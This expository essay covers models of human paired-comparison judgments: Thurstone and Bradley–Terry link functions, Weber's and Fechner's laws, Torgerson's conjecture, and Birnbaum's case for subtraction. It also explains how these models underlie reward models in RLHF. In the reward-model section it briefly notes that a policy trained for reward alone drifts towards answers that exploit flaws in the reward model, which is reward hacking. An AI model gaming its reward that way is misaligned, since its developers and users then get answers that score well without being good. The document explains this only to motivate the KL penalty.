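# Whether human comparison judgments follow value differences, value ratios or neither

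## Comparisons, values and link functions

A paired comparison is a judgment about which of two options is better, or has more of some quality such as weight or brightness. Psychologists have used paired comparisons since the nineteenth century to measure sensations and attitudes. Chess federations use game results similarly to rate players, and AI developers use comparisons to train chatbots. In each case, someone estimates a value for every option from a record of which option won, and this requires an assumption about how the chance of winning depends on the two options' values. Most people who do this now assume that it depends on the difference between the values. Some of the oldest evidence in psychology points to the ratio instead, and some patterns of choice fit neither rule.

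### One rater and two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice doesn't show how strong the preference was, since a slight preference and an overwhelming one would both have produced it.

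Repeating a comparison can show how far apart two items are, which a single choice cannot. If a rater could judge the same pair many times without remembering earlier answers, the choices would not all agree. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory on this inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He concluded that an observer's inner response to a stimulus fluctuates from one occasion to the next, but left open whether that response was psychical, neural or chemical. The share of occasions on which A beats B is then an estimate of the probability that A wins. A probability of 55% suggests a near tie, and 99% a wide gap.

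Raters of AI answers seldom see a pair twice, so developers pool choices across people. Thurstone treated pooled choices as a separate case, with the extra assumption that the excellence different judges see in a specimen follows a normal distribution. He thought this assumption safe unless prejudices split the group. If half the raters love terse answers and half dislike them, a terse answer can win 50% of its comparisons with a longer one even if no rater finds the two equally good.

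The value of an option, v, is how good or how intense it is on the scale of interest. Its score, r, is the number a fitted model assigns it. Scores are estimated from choices, so they need not match the values.

### Weber's law and Fechner's logarithm

Researchers can measure the intensity of a physical stimulus independently, for instance by weighing an object on a balance, and compare the measurement with what people report. In the 1830s Ernst Heinrich Weber asked people to compare lifted weights. He found that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a constant fraction of its intensity, which is now called Weber's law.

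Answers vary from one trial to the next, so the classical threshold for a "noticeable" difference is a convention that summarizes choice probabilities. In *Perception in autism does not adhere to Weber's law*, participants compared standard weights of 300, 350, 400 and 450 g with twelve other weights each, in steps of 6 g. The study fitted an S-shaped curve to how often people called the comparison weight heavier, and defined the just noticeable difference as half the distance between the weights at which the curve crossed 25% and 75%.

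In *Finger Posture and Finger Load are Perceived Independently*, volunteers lifted a weight with each index finger and judged which was heavier. The just noticeable difference was 8.2 g against a 100 g reference and 23.3 g against a 250 g reference. As a fraction of the reference, it rose only from 8.2% to 9.3%, a change that was not statistically significant. Weber's law holds less well for very light weights. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, a typical participant needed a larger percentage difference around 10 g than around 112 g.

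*Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* extends Weber's law from a single threshold to every level of accuracy. Under this "ratio principle", the increment a person needs to choose correctly with probability p is a fixed fraction of the reference intensity, and the fraction depends on p. The probability of a correct choice therefore depends only on the ratio of the two intensities. Someone who correctly identifies 108 g as heavier than 100 g three times in four should do equally well with 216 g and 200 g.

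Gustav Fechner wanted a measure of the sensation itself. Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), started from Weber's law and added a premise about very small changes, that the increase in sensation is proportional to the increase in the stimulus. Writing S for sensation and I for intensity, he combined the two as

dS = k · dI / I

where k is a constant that depends on the units. Adding up these small steps from the threshold intensity I₀, at which sensation begins, gives

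S = k · ln(I / I₀)

Fechner's law is that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity. Fechner illustrated it with a table of logarithms to base ten. Going from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100 adds the same 0.0414 to the logarithm. Adding 10 raises the logarithm by 0.30 when starting from 10, but by only 0.0043 when starting from 1,000.

Weber's law concerns which changes people detect. To get from it to his own law, Fechner had to assume that equally detectable changes are equally large as sensations. In a late defence, *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he relied on differences well above the threshold of detection. Astronomers had long sorted stars into classes of magnitude by eye, aiming at equal steps in apparent brightness. When others later measured the light, most of those steps turned out to be equal ratios. Fechner conceded in the same paper that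 Weber's law seems to fail altogether for very weak and very strong stimuli. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, instead attributed Weber's law to the act of judgment, which he thought works by the ratio between two sensations. Their disagreement is an early form of the one between difference and ratio rules, and it is hard to settle from choices alone because a logarithm turns ratios into differences.

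### The Thurstone model

Thurstone's theory yields a formula for the choice probability once one specifies the noise. In the simplest version, his Case V, the noise has the same spread for every option, and here it is also independent from one option to the other. Let option i have value v_i. On a given occasion the rater feels v_i + e_i, where e_i is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Option j is felt as v_j + e_j in the same way. The rater chooses i when

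v_i + e_i > v_j + e_j, that is, when e_j − e_i < v_i − v_j

The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, 2s². Its standard deviation is therefore s√2, and

P(i over j) = Φ( (v_i − v_j) / (s√2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A gap of one noise standard deviation gives a 76% chance of choosing the better option, and a gap of two gives 92%. Thurstone ran the calculation in reverse. He converted an observed share of choices into its point on the normal curve and multiplied by 1.4142, the square root of two, to get the distance between the options.

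Only the difference enters the formula, so options worth 2 and 1 produce the same choices as options worth 102 and 101. This result depends on equal noise and would fail if noise grew with intensity, as defenders of the ratio rule suspect it does. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling. His full equation gives each option its own noise and allows the two noises to be correlated. For example, a reader in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting specimens in a pair, so the gap between them varies less than it would if the noise were independent.

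Thurstone also did not claim that a mental scale exists before the data. He defined the scale as the spacing of the options that makes the noise normally distributed, and proposed checking whether different stimuli lead to the same spacing. A Thurstone scale can pass that check and still differ from the value a researcher cares about.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The other standard model came out of the rating of players. As *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts, Ernst Zermelo had published it by the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. For options with positive values,

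P(i over j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j)

An option worth 3 beats an option worth 1 in three comparisons out of four, and so does an option worth 30 against one worth 10. The second notation replaces each value by a score, r = ln v. Substituting exp(r) for v and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

The curve on the right is the logistic function. It is easiest to understand in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.10. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring i to j are r_i − r_j, the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

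Both models have the form P(i over j) = F(r_i − r_j). The link function F is the curve that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, place the two models in a wider family of this kind. They also note that Thurstone's argument produces the logistic curve when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one.

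Ten options make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but a model with one score per option has only nine free numbers. The model relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold: the scores are on the same scale as the values, the curve F has the right shape, and there is some curve with which a single score per option can reproduce the choices.

### Where the two curves differ

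The normal and logistic curves stay within one percentage point of each other everywhere if the value gap is multiplied by about 1.7 before applying the logistic function. In the table, the multiplier is 1.702 and the value gap is in standard deviations of the noise difference.

| Gap | Better option wins, normal curve | Better option wins, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
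| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.40% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.89% |

In the middle, the logistic and normal curves differ too little to matter for most purposes. At a gap of 0.5, a researcher would need roughly 2,400 answers about one pair to bring the standard error down to the size of the difference. The choice of curve matters more in the tails, where the important quantity is how often the worse option wins. At a gap of 3, the logistic curve gives these upsets about four and a half times as often as the normal curve, and at a gap of 4, about 35 times as often. They are rare under either curve, however, and a rater who presses the wrong key once in 200 comparisons adds about as many upsets as the difference between the curves at a gap of 3. The best conversion factor also depends on which part of the curve is of interest. Linacre's *The Normal Cumulative Distribution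 Function and the Logistic Ogive* suggests multiplying by 1.63 instead of 1.7 (a squared factor of 2.65 instead of 2.89) for practical work with success rates above 70%.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's preferences. Developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into one number, the reward r(x, y).

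Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that the rater chose (y_c) and the answer that the rater rejected (y_r). The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. Its average over the dataset is smallest for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to the reward gap equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so a comparison that the model already predicted correctly with 99% confidence has almost no further effect.

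The model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so it can make predictions for answers that no rater has seen, as Fang and colleagues note. Sharing parameters also replaces the repeated trials of a psychology laboratory, because the model estimates a probability from many similar pairs. The zero of the reward scale is still arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts because adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to one prompt does not change the loss.

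Developers use the reward model in two main ways. One is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so any change to the scale that preserves the order results in the same answer.

The other use is further training. A policy, in this setting, is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training for reward alone tends to drive the policy towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference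 model's. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off, the KL-regularised policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution. If the reference model produces two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 2, then with β = 1 the policy produces the better answer about 7.4 times as often as the other. If the rewards differ by 4, it does so about 55 times as often. The sizes of the gaps therefore matter as well as their order, and those sizes come from the link function in the loss. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons, but Liu and colleagues point out that it keeps the same Bradley–Terry link.

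### Difference, ratio or neither

Under the difference rule, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their values, so a one-point advantage counts as much between two excellent answers as between two poor ones. Under the ratio rule, the probability depends only on the ratio of the values, so a one-point advantage counts for less as both answers improve. Those who reject both rules hold that choices also depend on other things, such as which particular options the rater is comparing, and that sometimes the choices can't be reproduced by giving each option a single number.

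## How one set of choices fits both a difference rule and a ratio rule

Suppose a rater compares three options whose values are 1, 2 and 10, and chooses option i over option j with probability v_i / (v_i + v_j), the ratio form of the Bradley–Terry model. A researcher who doesn't know these values would get identical predictions from the model's logistic form with scores of 0, 0.693 and 2.303, which are the natural logs of the values.

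| Pair | Ratio of values | Difference of scores | Better option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 10 against 2 | 5 | 1.609 | 0.833 |
| 10 against 1 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.909 |

The scores are the logarithms of the values. That substitution, already familiar from the Bradley–Terry model, also works for a ratio rule with any other curve. If the probability is some increasing function G of the ratio v_i / v_j, then writing r = ln v gives

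P(i over j) = G( v_i / v_j ) = G( exp(r_i − r_j) ) = F(r_i − r_j)

where F(d) is simply G(exp(d)). Any ratio rule on v is therefore a difference rule on ln v. In the other direction, any difference rule on v is a ratio rule on exp(v). The only restriction is that a ratio rule needs positive values, since neither a ratio rule nor a logarithm makes sense for an option worth zero or less.

With the values 1, 2 and 10, the step from 2 to 10 is eight times as large as the step from 1 to 2, but with the corresponding scores it is only about 2.3 times as large. The values and the scores give the same probability for every choice, so collecting more choices would not help decide between them.

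If the values were known, adding a fourth option worth 3 would distinguish the two rules. Under the ratio rule, it would beat the option worth 2 in 60% of comparisons, while the option worth 2 would beat the option worth 1 in 66.7%. Under a difference rule with the same values, the two percentages would be equal because both gaps are 1. However, choices alone do not reveal the values.

### Torgerson's conjecture

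Asking people directly about differences and ratios may not remove the ambiguity. *On Subjective Intensity and Its Measurement* (Narens, 1997) quotes at length a 1961 discussion by the psychologist Warren Torgerson of experiments that had done this. Some experimenters had asked people to space stimuli at equal subjective distances. Others had asked for subjective ratios, for instance by having people pick a tone half as loud as another. If people could judge both on one set of sensations, plotting one resulting scale against the other should give a straight line. The plot was curved, but it became nearly straight when Torgerson took the logarithm of the ratio scale. Stimuli at equal subjective distances were therefore also at roughly equal subjective ratios.

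For ordinary quantities, equal differences and equal ratios give different midpoints. The number halfway between 1 and 9 is 5 if the two differences have to be equal, and 3 if the two ratios have to be equal. *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (Narens, 2006) reviews a 1954 loudness experiment by Wendell Garner in which listeners adjusted a tone between two others, once to equalise the differences and once to equalise the ratios. Thirteen of the eighteen listeners chose the same setting both times, so the pattern is common but not universal.

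Torgerson conjectured that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli. In Narens's exact statement of the conjecture, the pairs a listener judges to stand in a given ratio, such as "twice as loud", are the same pairs the listener judges to differ by some fixed amount. On this view the relation is neither a ratio nor a difference, because those belong to the number system, and people report it in whichever terms the experimenter asks for. An experimenter who writes the relation as a subtraction derives a scale s, and one who writes it as a division derives exp(s). Torgerson said that choosing between these descriptions would be a "decision, not a discovery" (quoted in Hagerty and Birnbaum, 1978, *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*).

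The conjecture can be tested. Hagerty and Birnbaum point out that ratios and differences can rank the same pairs differently. For example, 7/5 is smaller than 2/1, but 7 − 5 is larger than 2 − 1. People who could perform both operations should therefore produce two rankings of the same pairs, one when told to judge ratios and another when told to judge differences. If they produce only one, the evidence favours a single relation but doesn't settle whether to call it a difference or a ratio.

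In 1872, the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau had to choose between a difference rule and a ratio rule. He had asked eight artists to each paint a grey midway between a black disk and a white disk. Their greys were almost identical, although they had worked under different illumination. Brighter light multiplies the light from every disk by the same factor, so the physical ratios stay the same. Plateau assumed that "midway" meant equal ratios of sensation, and Narens shows how this leads to a law in which sensation is a power of physical intensity. Reading "midway" as equal differences of sensation leads instead to Fechner's logarithm. Plateau knew this and wrote in a footnote that constant ratios seemed to him "more rational", but he could not have used the painted disks to test which reading was right.

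### Narens's explanation

Narens thought that Torgerson had redescribed the finding in mental terms without explaining it. Narens's account treats an instruction, such as "find a tone three times as loud as this one" or "find a tone that is louder than this one by a given amount", as a function that takes one stimulus and returns another. He assumes that people work out each response from their sensations and the relations among them, and that no individual sensation has a special role in the process, a property he calls homogeneity. Together with some mild assumptions about ordering, homogeneity implies that there is a scale on which each of these functions multiplies by a constant, whether the instruction mentions ratios or differences.

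The mathematics is short in the version that Narens gave in 2006. Suppose that ratio and difference instructions both operate on one ratio scale of sensation, such that a change of unit makes no difference to how either of them works. Let f(t) be the response to a stimulus of intensity t. Multiplying the input by any positive number s must then multiply the response by s too:

f(s · t) = s · f(t)

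Setting t = 1 gives f(s) = s · f(1), so f multiplies every input by the same constant, f(1). A function that adds 3 breaks the condition because it turns 2 into 5 and 4 into 7, so doubling the input doesn't double the output. If people told to produce a difference use this common scale, they must therefore multiply, and equal "differences" are then equal ratios.

Taking logarithms would turn all of these multiplications into additions, so they do not show that the ratio rule is correct. Narens explains why the two kinds of judgment coincide, but what to call them is still a matter of decision, as Torgerson said.

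The assumption of a common scale could be false, and it can be tested by changing the order of two steps. Multiplying a number by two constants gives the same result in either order, but tripling and adding do not. For example, tripling 2 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 and then tripling gives 9. Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann ran such a test in 2003 with six listeners, and Narens reports the results. Starting from a tone of 65 decibels, the listeners made a tone two or three times as loud, and also made a tone louder by the difference they heard between two reference tones (50 and 58 decibels, or 50 and 62). They did these steps in both orders. For four of the six, the order made no detectable difference, as the conjecture predicts. Six listeners is a small sample, and failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than measuring an effect, but the proportion is close to Garner's.

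Homogeneity would fail if some sensation had a special role, such as serving as a fixed reference point. Narens also expects it may fail in more complicated tasks where the response depends on several stimuli, because people may use those stimuli as context.

### What choices do fix

Choices don't determine whether the relation should be called a difference or a ratio, but they narrow down the scale considerably. How far they narrow it depends on whether the researcher assumes a link function in advance. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) restates Duncan Luce's 1959 theorem about choices from menus of any size. Luce's main condition is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. If every option also has some chance of being chosen, the choices follow the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the unit of the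 scores and leaves only their zero point arbitrary.

Now let the link be any strictly increasing curve. Suppose that scores r with a link F reproduce all the choice probabilities, and that different scores r′ with a link F′ reproduce them equally well. Two pairs with the same gap in r have the same probability, so they must also have the same gap in r′. This means that some increasing function m turns one kind of gap into the other:

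r′_i − r′_j = m( r_i − r_j )

Take three options, a, b and c, and write u for the gap r_a − r_b and w for the gap r_b − r_c. The gap between a and c is the sum of the two, in either set of scores, so

m(u + w) = m(u) + m(w)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting w = u gives m(2u) = 2m(u), and repeating the step gives m(nu) = n · m(u) for every whole number n. Applying this to u/n gives m(u/n) = m(u)/n. The function is therefore proportional to the gap at every fractional multiple of u, and because it is increasing, it must be proportional at every value in between as well. So m(u) = k · u for some positive k, and r′ = k · r + b. Two difference scales that fit the same choices can differ only in their unit, k, and their origin, b.

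If choices follow a ratio rule on a scale v, they also follow a difference rule on ln v. The only other scales on which they follow a difference rule are those that differ from ln v only in unit and origin.

The argument needs a set of options that supplies every gap in the equation, and three options are far too few. The raw values 1, 2 and 10 could serve as difference scores for the choices in the table. Their gaps are 1, 8 and 9, and an odd-looking but increasing link could map these to the probabilities 0.667, 0.833 and 0.909. Adding the option worth 3 rules this out, because its gap from 2 is also 1 but goes with a different probability. Each further option rules out more scales in the same way. *Recovering utility* (2023) makes the more general point that a proof of uniqueness is necessary but not sufficient for recovering a utility from finite choice data.

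Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a version of the result for language models, to support training them without assuming a link. The proof requires at least three possible answers. It also requires that, for every gap u within the range of the scores and every small gap w, some prompt has three answers whose scores are separated by those gaps. The scores then share one unit across all prompts.

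### Why v and v squared fit equally well

An arbitrary unit does little harm to a difference scale, much as a change from metres to feet does little harm to a map. It matters much more for ratios. If r can be replaced by k · r + b, then the corresponding ratio-rule value, v = exp(r), can be replaced by

exp(k · r + b) = exp(b) · v^k

Setting k = 2 and b = 0 squares the values 1, 2 and 10, giving 1, 4 and 100. The choice probabilities stay at 0.667, 0.833 and 0.909 if the rule becomes √v_i / (√v_i + √v_j), which is still a ratio rule. But the best option is now worth a hundred times as much as the worst, up from ten times. Measurement theorists call a scale that allows such changes a log-interval scale. It fixes the order of the options but not how many times better one is than another.

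The Bradley–Terry model does not avoid the problem by setting k to 1, because that value comes from the curve it assumes. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call a utility "relatively cardinal" if it is unique up to origin and unit only within a chosen format of representation, and "absolutely cardinal" if it is that unique without such a condition. Their main example is expected utility, which ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. The utilities of the outcomes are unique up to origin and unit as long as one insists on averaging. But the exponential of the average ranks the gambles in the same order, so preferences among gambles do not by themselves require averaging. Similarly, choice probabilities fix a difference scale only if one has decided to write them as differences.

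Within that format, changing the unit or origin does not change how many times larger one score gap is than another. In the example, the gap between the best and middle options is 2.32 times the gap between the middle and worst options, and squaring the values leaves that figure unchanged. Interpreting the figure in terms of value requires knowing whether value is r, exp(r) or something else. A developer who treats r as the value when the value is exp(r) understates the largest gaps and so trains the language model towards the wrong trade-offs.

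### Measuring value a second way

The two rules can be tested against each other when v is measured independently of the choices. A researcher can then fit difference scores to the choices and plot them against both v and ln v. A straight line against v supports the difference rule, and a straight line against ln v supports the ratio rule. If neither plot is straight, the result counts against both rules on that scale of value, even if a single score per option still reproduces the choices.

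Physical units are the cleanest second measurement. Narens observes that Weber's law depends on them completely. For any regular pattern of thresholds, one can construct a scale on which the threshold is a constant fraction of the intensity. Weber discovered that grams, which he had not constructed for this purpose, come close to being such a scale. But the quality of an essay has no physical unit, and even for weights, the value of interest may be the sensation rather than the physical intensity.

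People can rate almost anything, but ratings introduce a new unknown curve between what people feel and the number they write down. Hagerty and Birnbaum note that nobody would suppose a sensation had changed because the experimenter switched from 9 categories to 20. Asking for ratios does not remove the problem. In loudness experiments by Ellermeier and Faulhammer, which Narens reviews, listeners made a tone three times as loud and then made the result twice as loud. The final tone was roughly the one they produced when asked for "twelve times as loud", rather than "six times", so they evidently did not use "two" and "three" in their arithmetical sense.

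Money has a natural zero, so five dollars is five times one dollar. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) used money to measure the value of chatbot answers. Five raters gave more than 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The paper argues that how often people choose one option over another doesn't show how much better it is. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and about as many will prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice, although the second improvement matters far more.

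Whitfill and Slocum also found that the stated payments were more concentrated around their peak, with thinner tails, than a logistic distribution, and they treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The inference is weak because the model restricts how answers to one pair vary when the question is repeated, but not how value gaps are spread across thousands of different pairs. The payments were also hypothetical, and as Baccelli and Mongin explain, money measures utility differences only if people value it the same way whichever option they hold.

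Researchers can offer people gambles instead of asking them for numbers. Suppose a person can choose between an even chance of the options worth 3 and 1, and the option worth 2 for certain. If expected utility holds and v is the utility, the person is indifferent, since both average 2. If ln v is the utility, the gamble averages only 0.549 against 0.693 for the certain option, and the person declines it. The answer depends on using the expected-utility format and on people neither liking nor disliking gambling itself. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1957 experiment in which Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel had trouble producing an even chance, because participants seemed to prefer heads to tails, or odd numbers to even ones. The experimenters had to engrave a die with two meaningless syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, and their data still did not settle whether expected utility held.

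The remaining approach is to ask about differences themselves. In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The trade she picks is the one with the larger gain in utility. Baccelli and Mongin find this convincing for improvements but less so for losses, where an experimenter would have to force her to accept one of two bad trades.

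An experimenter can also ask people to compare two differences directly, and Birnbaum's case for subtraction rests largely on these judgments. Hagerty and Birnbaum concede that exponentiating all the formulas in their theory would let a ratio theory reproduce the same rankings. They reject the ratio theory because it would then need two different scales for the same stimuli within a single task. Their argument is persuasive if one accepts that an option should keep the same value from one task to the next.

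## The case for differences

The psychologists Michael Birnbaum and Clairice Veit hold that people compare two items by subtraction, even when an experimenter asks for a ratio. Torgerson had proposed that people perceive a single relation between two stimuli, and thought that calling it a ratio or a difference was a matter of decision. Birnbaum and Veit think experiments can identify the relation as a difference.

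The argument for differences starts from the observation that many things people judge have no natural zero. Hagerty and Birnbaum give the example of asking for the ratio of Philadelphia's easterliness to Denver's. The question has no answer until someone picks a line to measure from. The distance between the two cities doesn't depend on that line, so people can still judge a difference. A person's likeableness plausibly works the same way. Loudness is a harder case because silence looks like a natural zero, so the theory has to rest on data there.

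The data are numbers people gave when asked how different two items were, or how many times greater one was than the other. They are not choice probabilities, so applying the results to choices requires further assumptions.

### Why two operations should produce two orders

Write s for how intense or likeable an item seems to a person. Birnbaum and Veit's theory consists of two equations:

"difference" response = J_D( s_j − s_i )

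"ratio" response = J_R( s_j − s_i )

The terms in quotation marks name the task the experimenter set, which may not be what the person did. J_D and J_R are judgment functions, rising curves that turn an impression into a response on the experimenter's scale. In practice J_D is nearly linear and J_R is nearly exponential. The rival two-operation theory keeps the first equation but replaces the difference in the second equation with the ratio s_j / s_i.

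Early experiments couldn't separate the two theories because people compared every stimulus with the same standard. If the standard is always 2, both the ratio and the difference rise as the other stimulus grows, so instructions to judge ratios and instructions to judge differences produce the same ranking. A factorial design solves this by pairing every item in one set with every item in another. It includes pairs that true ratios and true differences rank in opposite orders. For example, 4/1 is greater than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is less than 7 − 3. Birnbaum and Veit expect people to rank the pairs in the same order under both instructions.

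Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, admits that he is in the uncomfortable position of defending a null hypothesis, namely that ratio and difference judgments produce the same ranking. Even if the two rankings look alike, a small difference between them may have gone undetected. He therefore needed a rival theory that predicted how much the rankings should differ, and he built one from the work of the psychologists Stanley Rule and D. W. Curtis.

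Rule and Curtis had developed an idea of Fred Attneave's, that numbers have subjective sizes of their own. If the felt size of a number N grows as N^n, with n below 1, then a person who matches a number to a sensation will write down the sensation raised to the power m = 1/n. Their studies of numbers put n between 0.63 and 0.75, so m should lie between about 1.3 and 1.6. Ten experiments on judged differences gave an average m of 1.47. Birnbaum extended this to "ratios":

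"ratio" response = a · ( s_j / s_i )^m + b

With m = 1.47, someone who calls one weight "seven times" as heavy as another feels a ratio of only 3.76.

The exponent affects how far apart the two theories are. Take seven items spaced evenly in subjective value, and suppose that people call the seventh "seven times" the first. The formulas then predict these "ratio" responses for the two pairs in the example:

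| Theory | Fourth item against first | Seventh item against third |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations, m = 1 | 4.00 | 2.33 |
| Two operations, m = 1.47 | 3.57 | 2.68 |
| Two operations, m = 3 | 3.09 | 3.15 |
| Subtraction, exponential responses | 2.65 | 3.66 |

At m = 1.47, the two-operation theory still ranks the first pair higher, while subtraction clearly ranks the second pair higher. At m = 3, the felt values range only from 1 to 1.91, so ratios and differences rank the pairs in the same order. A good fit with a large m therefore gives little support to the two-operation theory.

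### Nine experiments

Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments in which people had judged both "ratios" and "differences" of the same pairs.

| What people judged | Design | Range of items |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviness of lifted weights | 7 × 7 | 50 to 200 g |
| Loudness of tones | 5 × 9 | 42 to 90 decibels |
| Darkness of dot patterns | 7 × 7 | 8 to 90 dots |
| Darkness of grey papers | 7 × 7 | seven shades |
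| Easterliness of US cities | 7 × 7 | San Francisco to Philadelphia |
| Westerliness of US cities | 7 × 7 | Philadelphia to San Francisco |
| Likeableness of adjectives | 4 × 7 | "cruel" to "sincere" |
| Pitch, small range | 5 × 9 | 191 to 844 Hz |
| Pitch, large range | 5 × 9 | 191 to 3,730 Hz |

In his first test, he averaged the logarithm of each item's "ratio" responses across all its partners and plotted the result against the item's average "difference" rating. If people subtract for both tasks and their "ratio" responses are exponential, both averages rise in proportion to s and the points fall on a straight line. If people use two operations, the first average follows the logarithm of s and the points fall on a curve that bulges above the line. In all nine experiments, the points lay below the curve that m = 1.47 predicts, and closer to the straight line.

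Averages can hide patterns in individual pairs, so Birnbaum next plotted each pair's "ratio" against its "difference". True ratios and differences would spread into a fan, because a difference of 4 can go with a ratio of 5 (from 5 and 1) or 2.33 (from 7 and 3). The observed points instead fell close to a single, roughly exponential rising curve, although responses to pairs that seemed nearly equal departed systematically from an exponential.

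Finally, Birnbaum fitted both theories to the numerical responses themselves. In a symmetric 7 × 7 experiment, this meant reproducing 98 average responses with ten adjustable parameters. With m fixed at 1.47, both theories had the same number of parameters, and the one-operation theory fitted better in all nine experiments. With m fixed at 3, it fitted better in all but the likeableness experiment. When he left m free, which gave the two-operation theory an extra parameter, the one-operation theory still did at least as well in all but one experiment. The best-fitting value of m then exceeded 3 in all but one case, at least twice the value Rule and Curtis had measured.

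The results are strong evidence against the two-operation theory that Birnbaum tested. They would be weaker evidence against a theory that let m be 3 or more for reasons unrelated to how people perceive numbers, because that theory would predict almost the same results as subtraction. All nine experiments also came from Birnbaum, Veit and their collaborators, and the wider literature is less uniform. *Non-symbolic estimation of big and small ratios with accurate and noisy feedback* (Morton, Grice and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies from several laboratories and finds no clear consensus, although most of the studies favoured a single operation, usually differences.

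### How subtraction can look like a ratio rule

"Ratio" judgments on their own often fit a ratio model well. The textbook chapter *Psychological Scaling with "Ratios" and "Differences"* (2016) gives an example from an online study of occupational prestige. On average, people called a physician 4.78 times as prestigious as a factory worker and 2.03 times as prestigious as a college professor. Plotted separately, the "ratio" judgments roughly fit a ratio pattern and the "difference" judgments roughly fit a difference pattern, as if people had followed both instructions.

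Birnbaum's explanation starts with the instructions. In several of the experiments, the examples of possible "ratio" responses were 12.5 for "one eighth", then 25, 50, 100 for "equal", 200, 400, and 800 for "eight times". Each number is double the one before. Suppose that a person sorts felt differences into seven evenly spaced classes and writes down the number beside the matching class. Each extra step of difference then doubles the response:

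response = 100 · 2^( s_j − s_i ) = 100 · 2^( s_j ) / 2^( s_i )

The right-hand side is a ratio model, although the person has only subtracted. The responses even multiply consistently, which seems to require ratios. If A is one step above B and B is one step above C, the person calls A "twice" B, B "twice" C, and A "four times" C.

The city experiments show this most clearly, because a ratio of easterliness has no meaning without a zero point. People still gave ratio judgments, and these fitted the ratio model. But Hagerty and Birnbaum report that the ratio model required distorted mental maps, which differed between judgments of easterliness and westerliness. The subtractive model required only one map for both, and that map resembled the real one.

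If the examples shape the responses, changing them should change the numbers people give for the same stimuli. Veit showed people the same grey papers with two sets of examples. The largest average "ratio" was 5.31 when the examples stopped at "four times" and 7.35 when they went up to "eight times". Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, had people compare a weight of 290 g with one of 20 g. The average answer was 11 times as heavy when the examples went up to 4, 8.3 times when they went up to 8, and 25 times when they went up to 32. The answer was higher with examples up to 4 than with examples up to 8, so people didn't simply copy the largest example. The rank order of the pairs stayed much the same.

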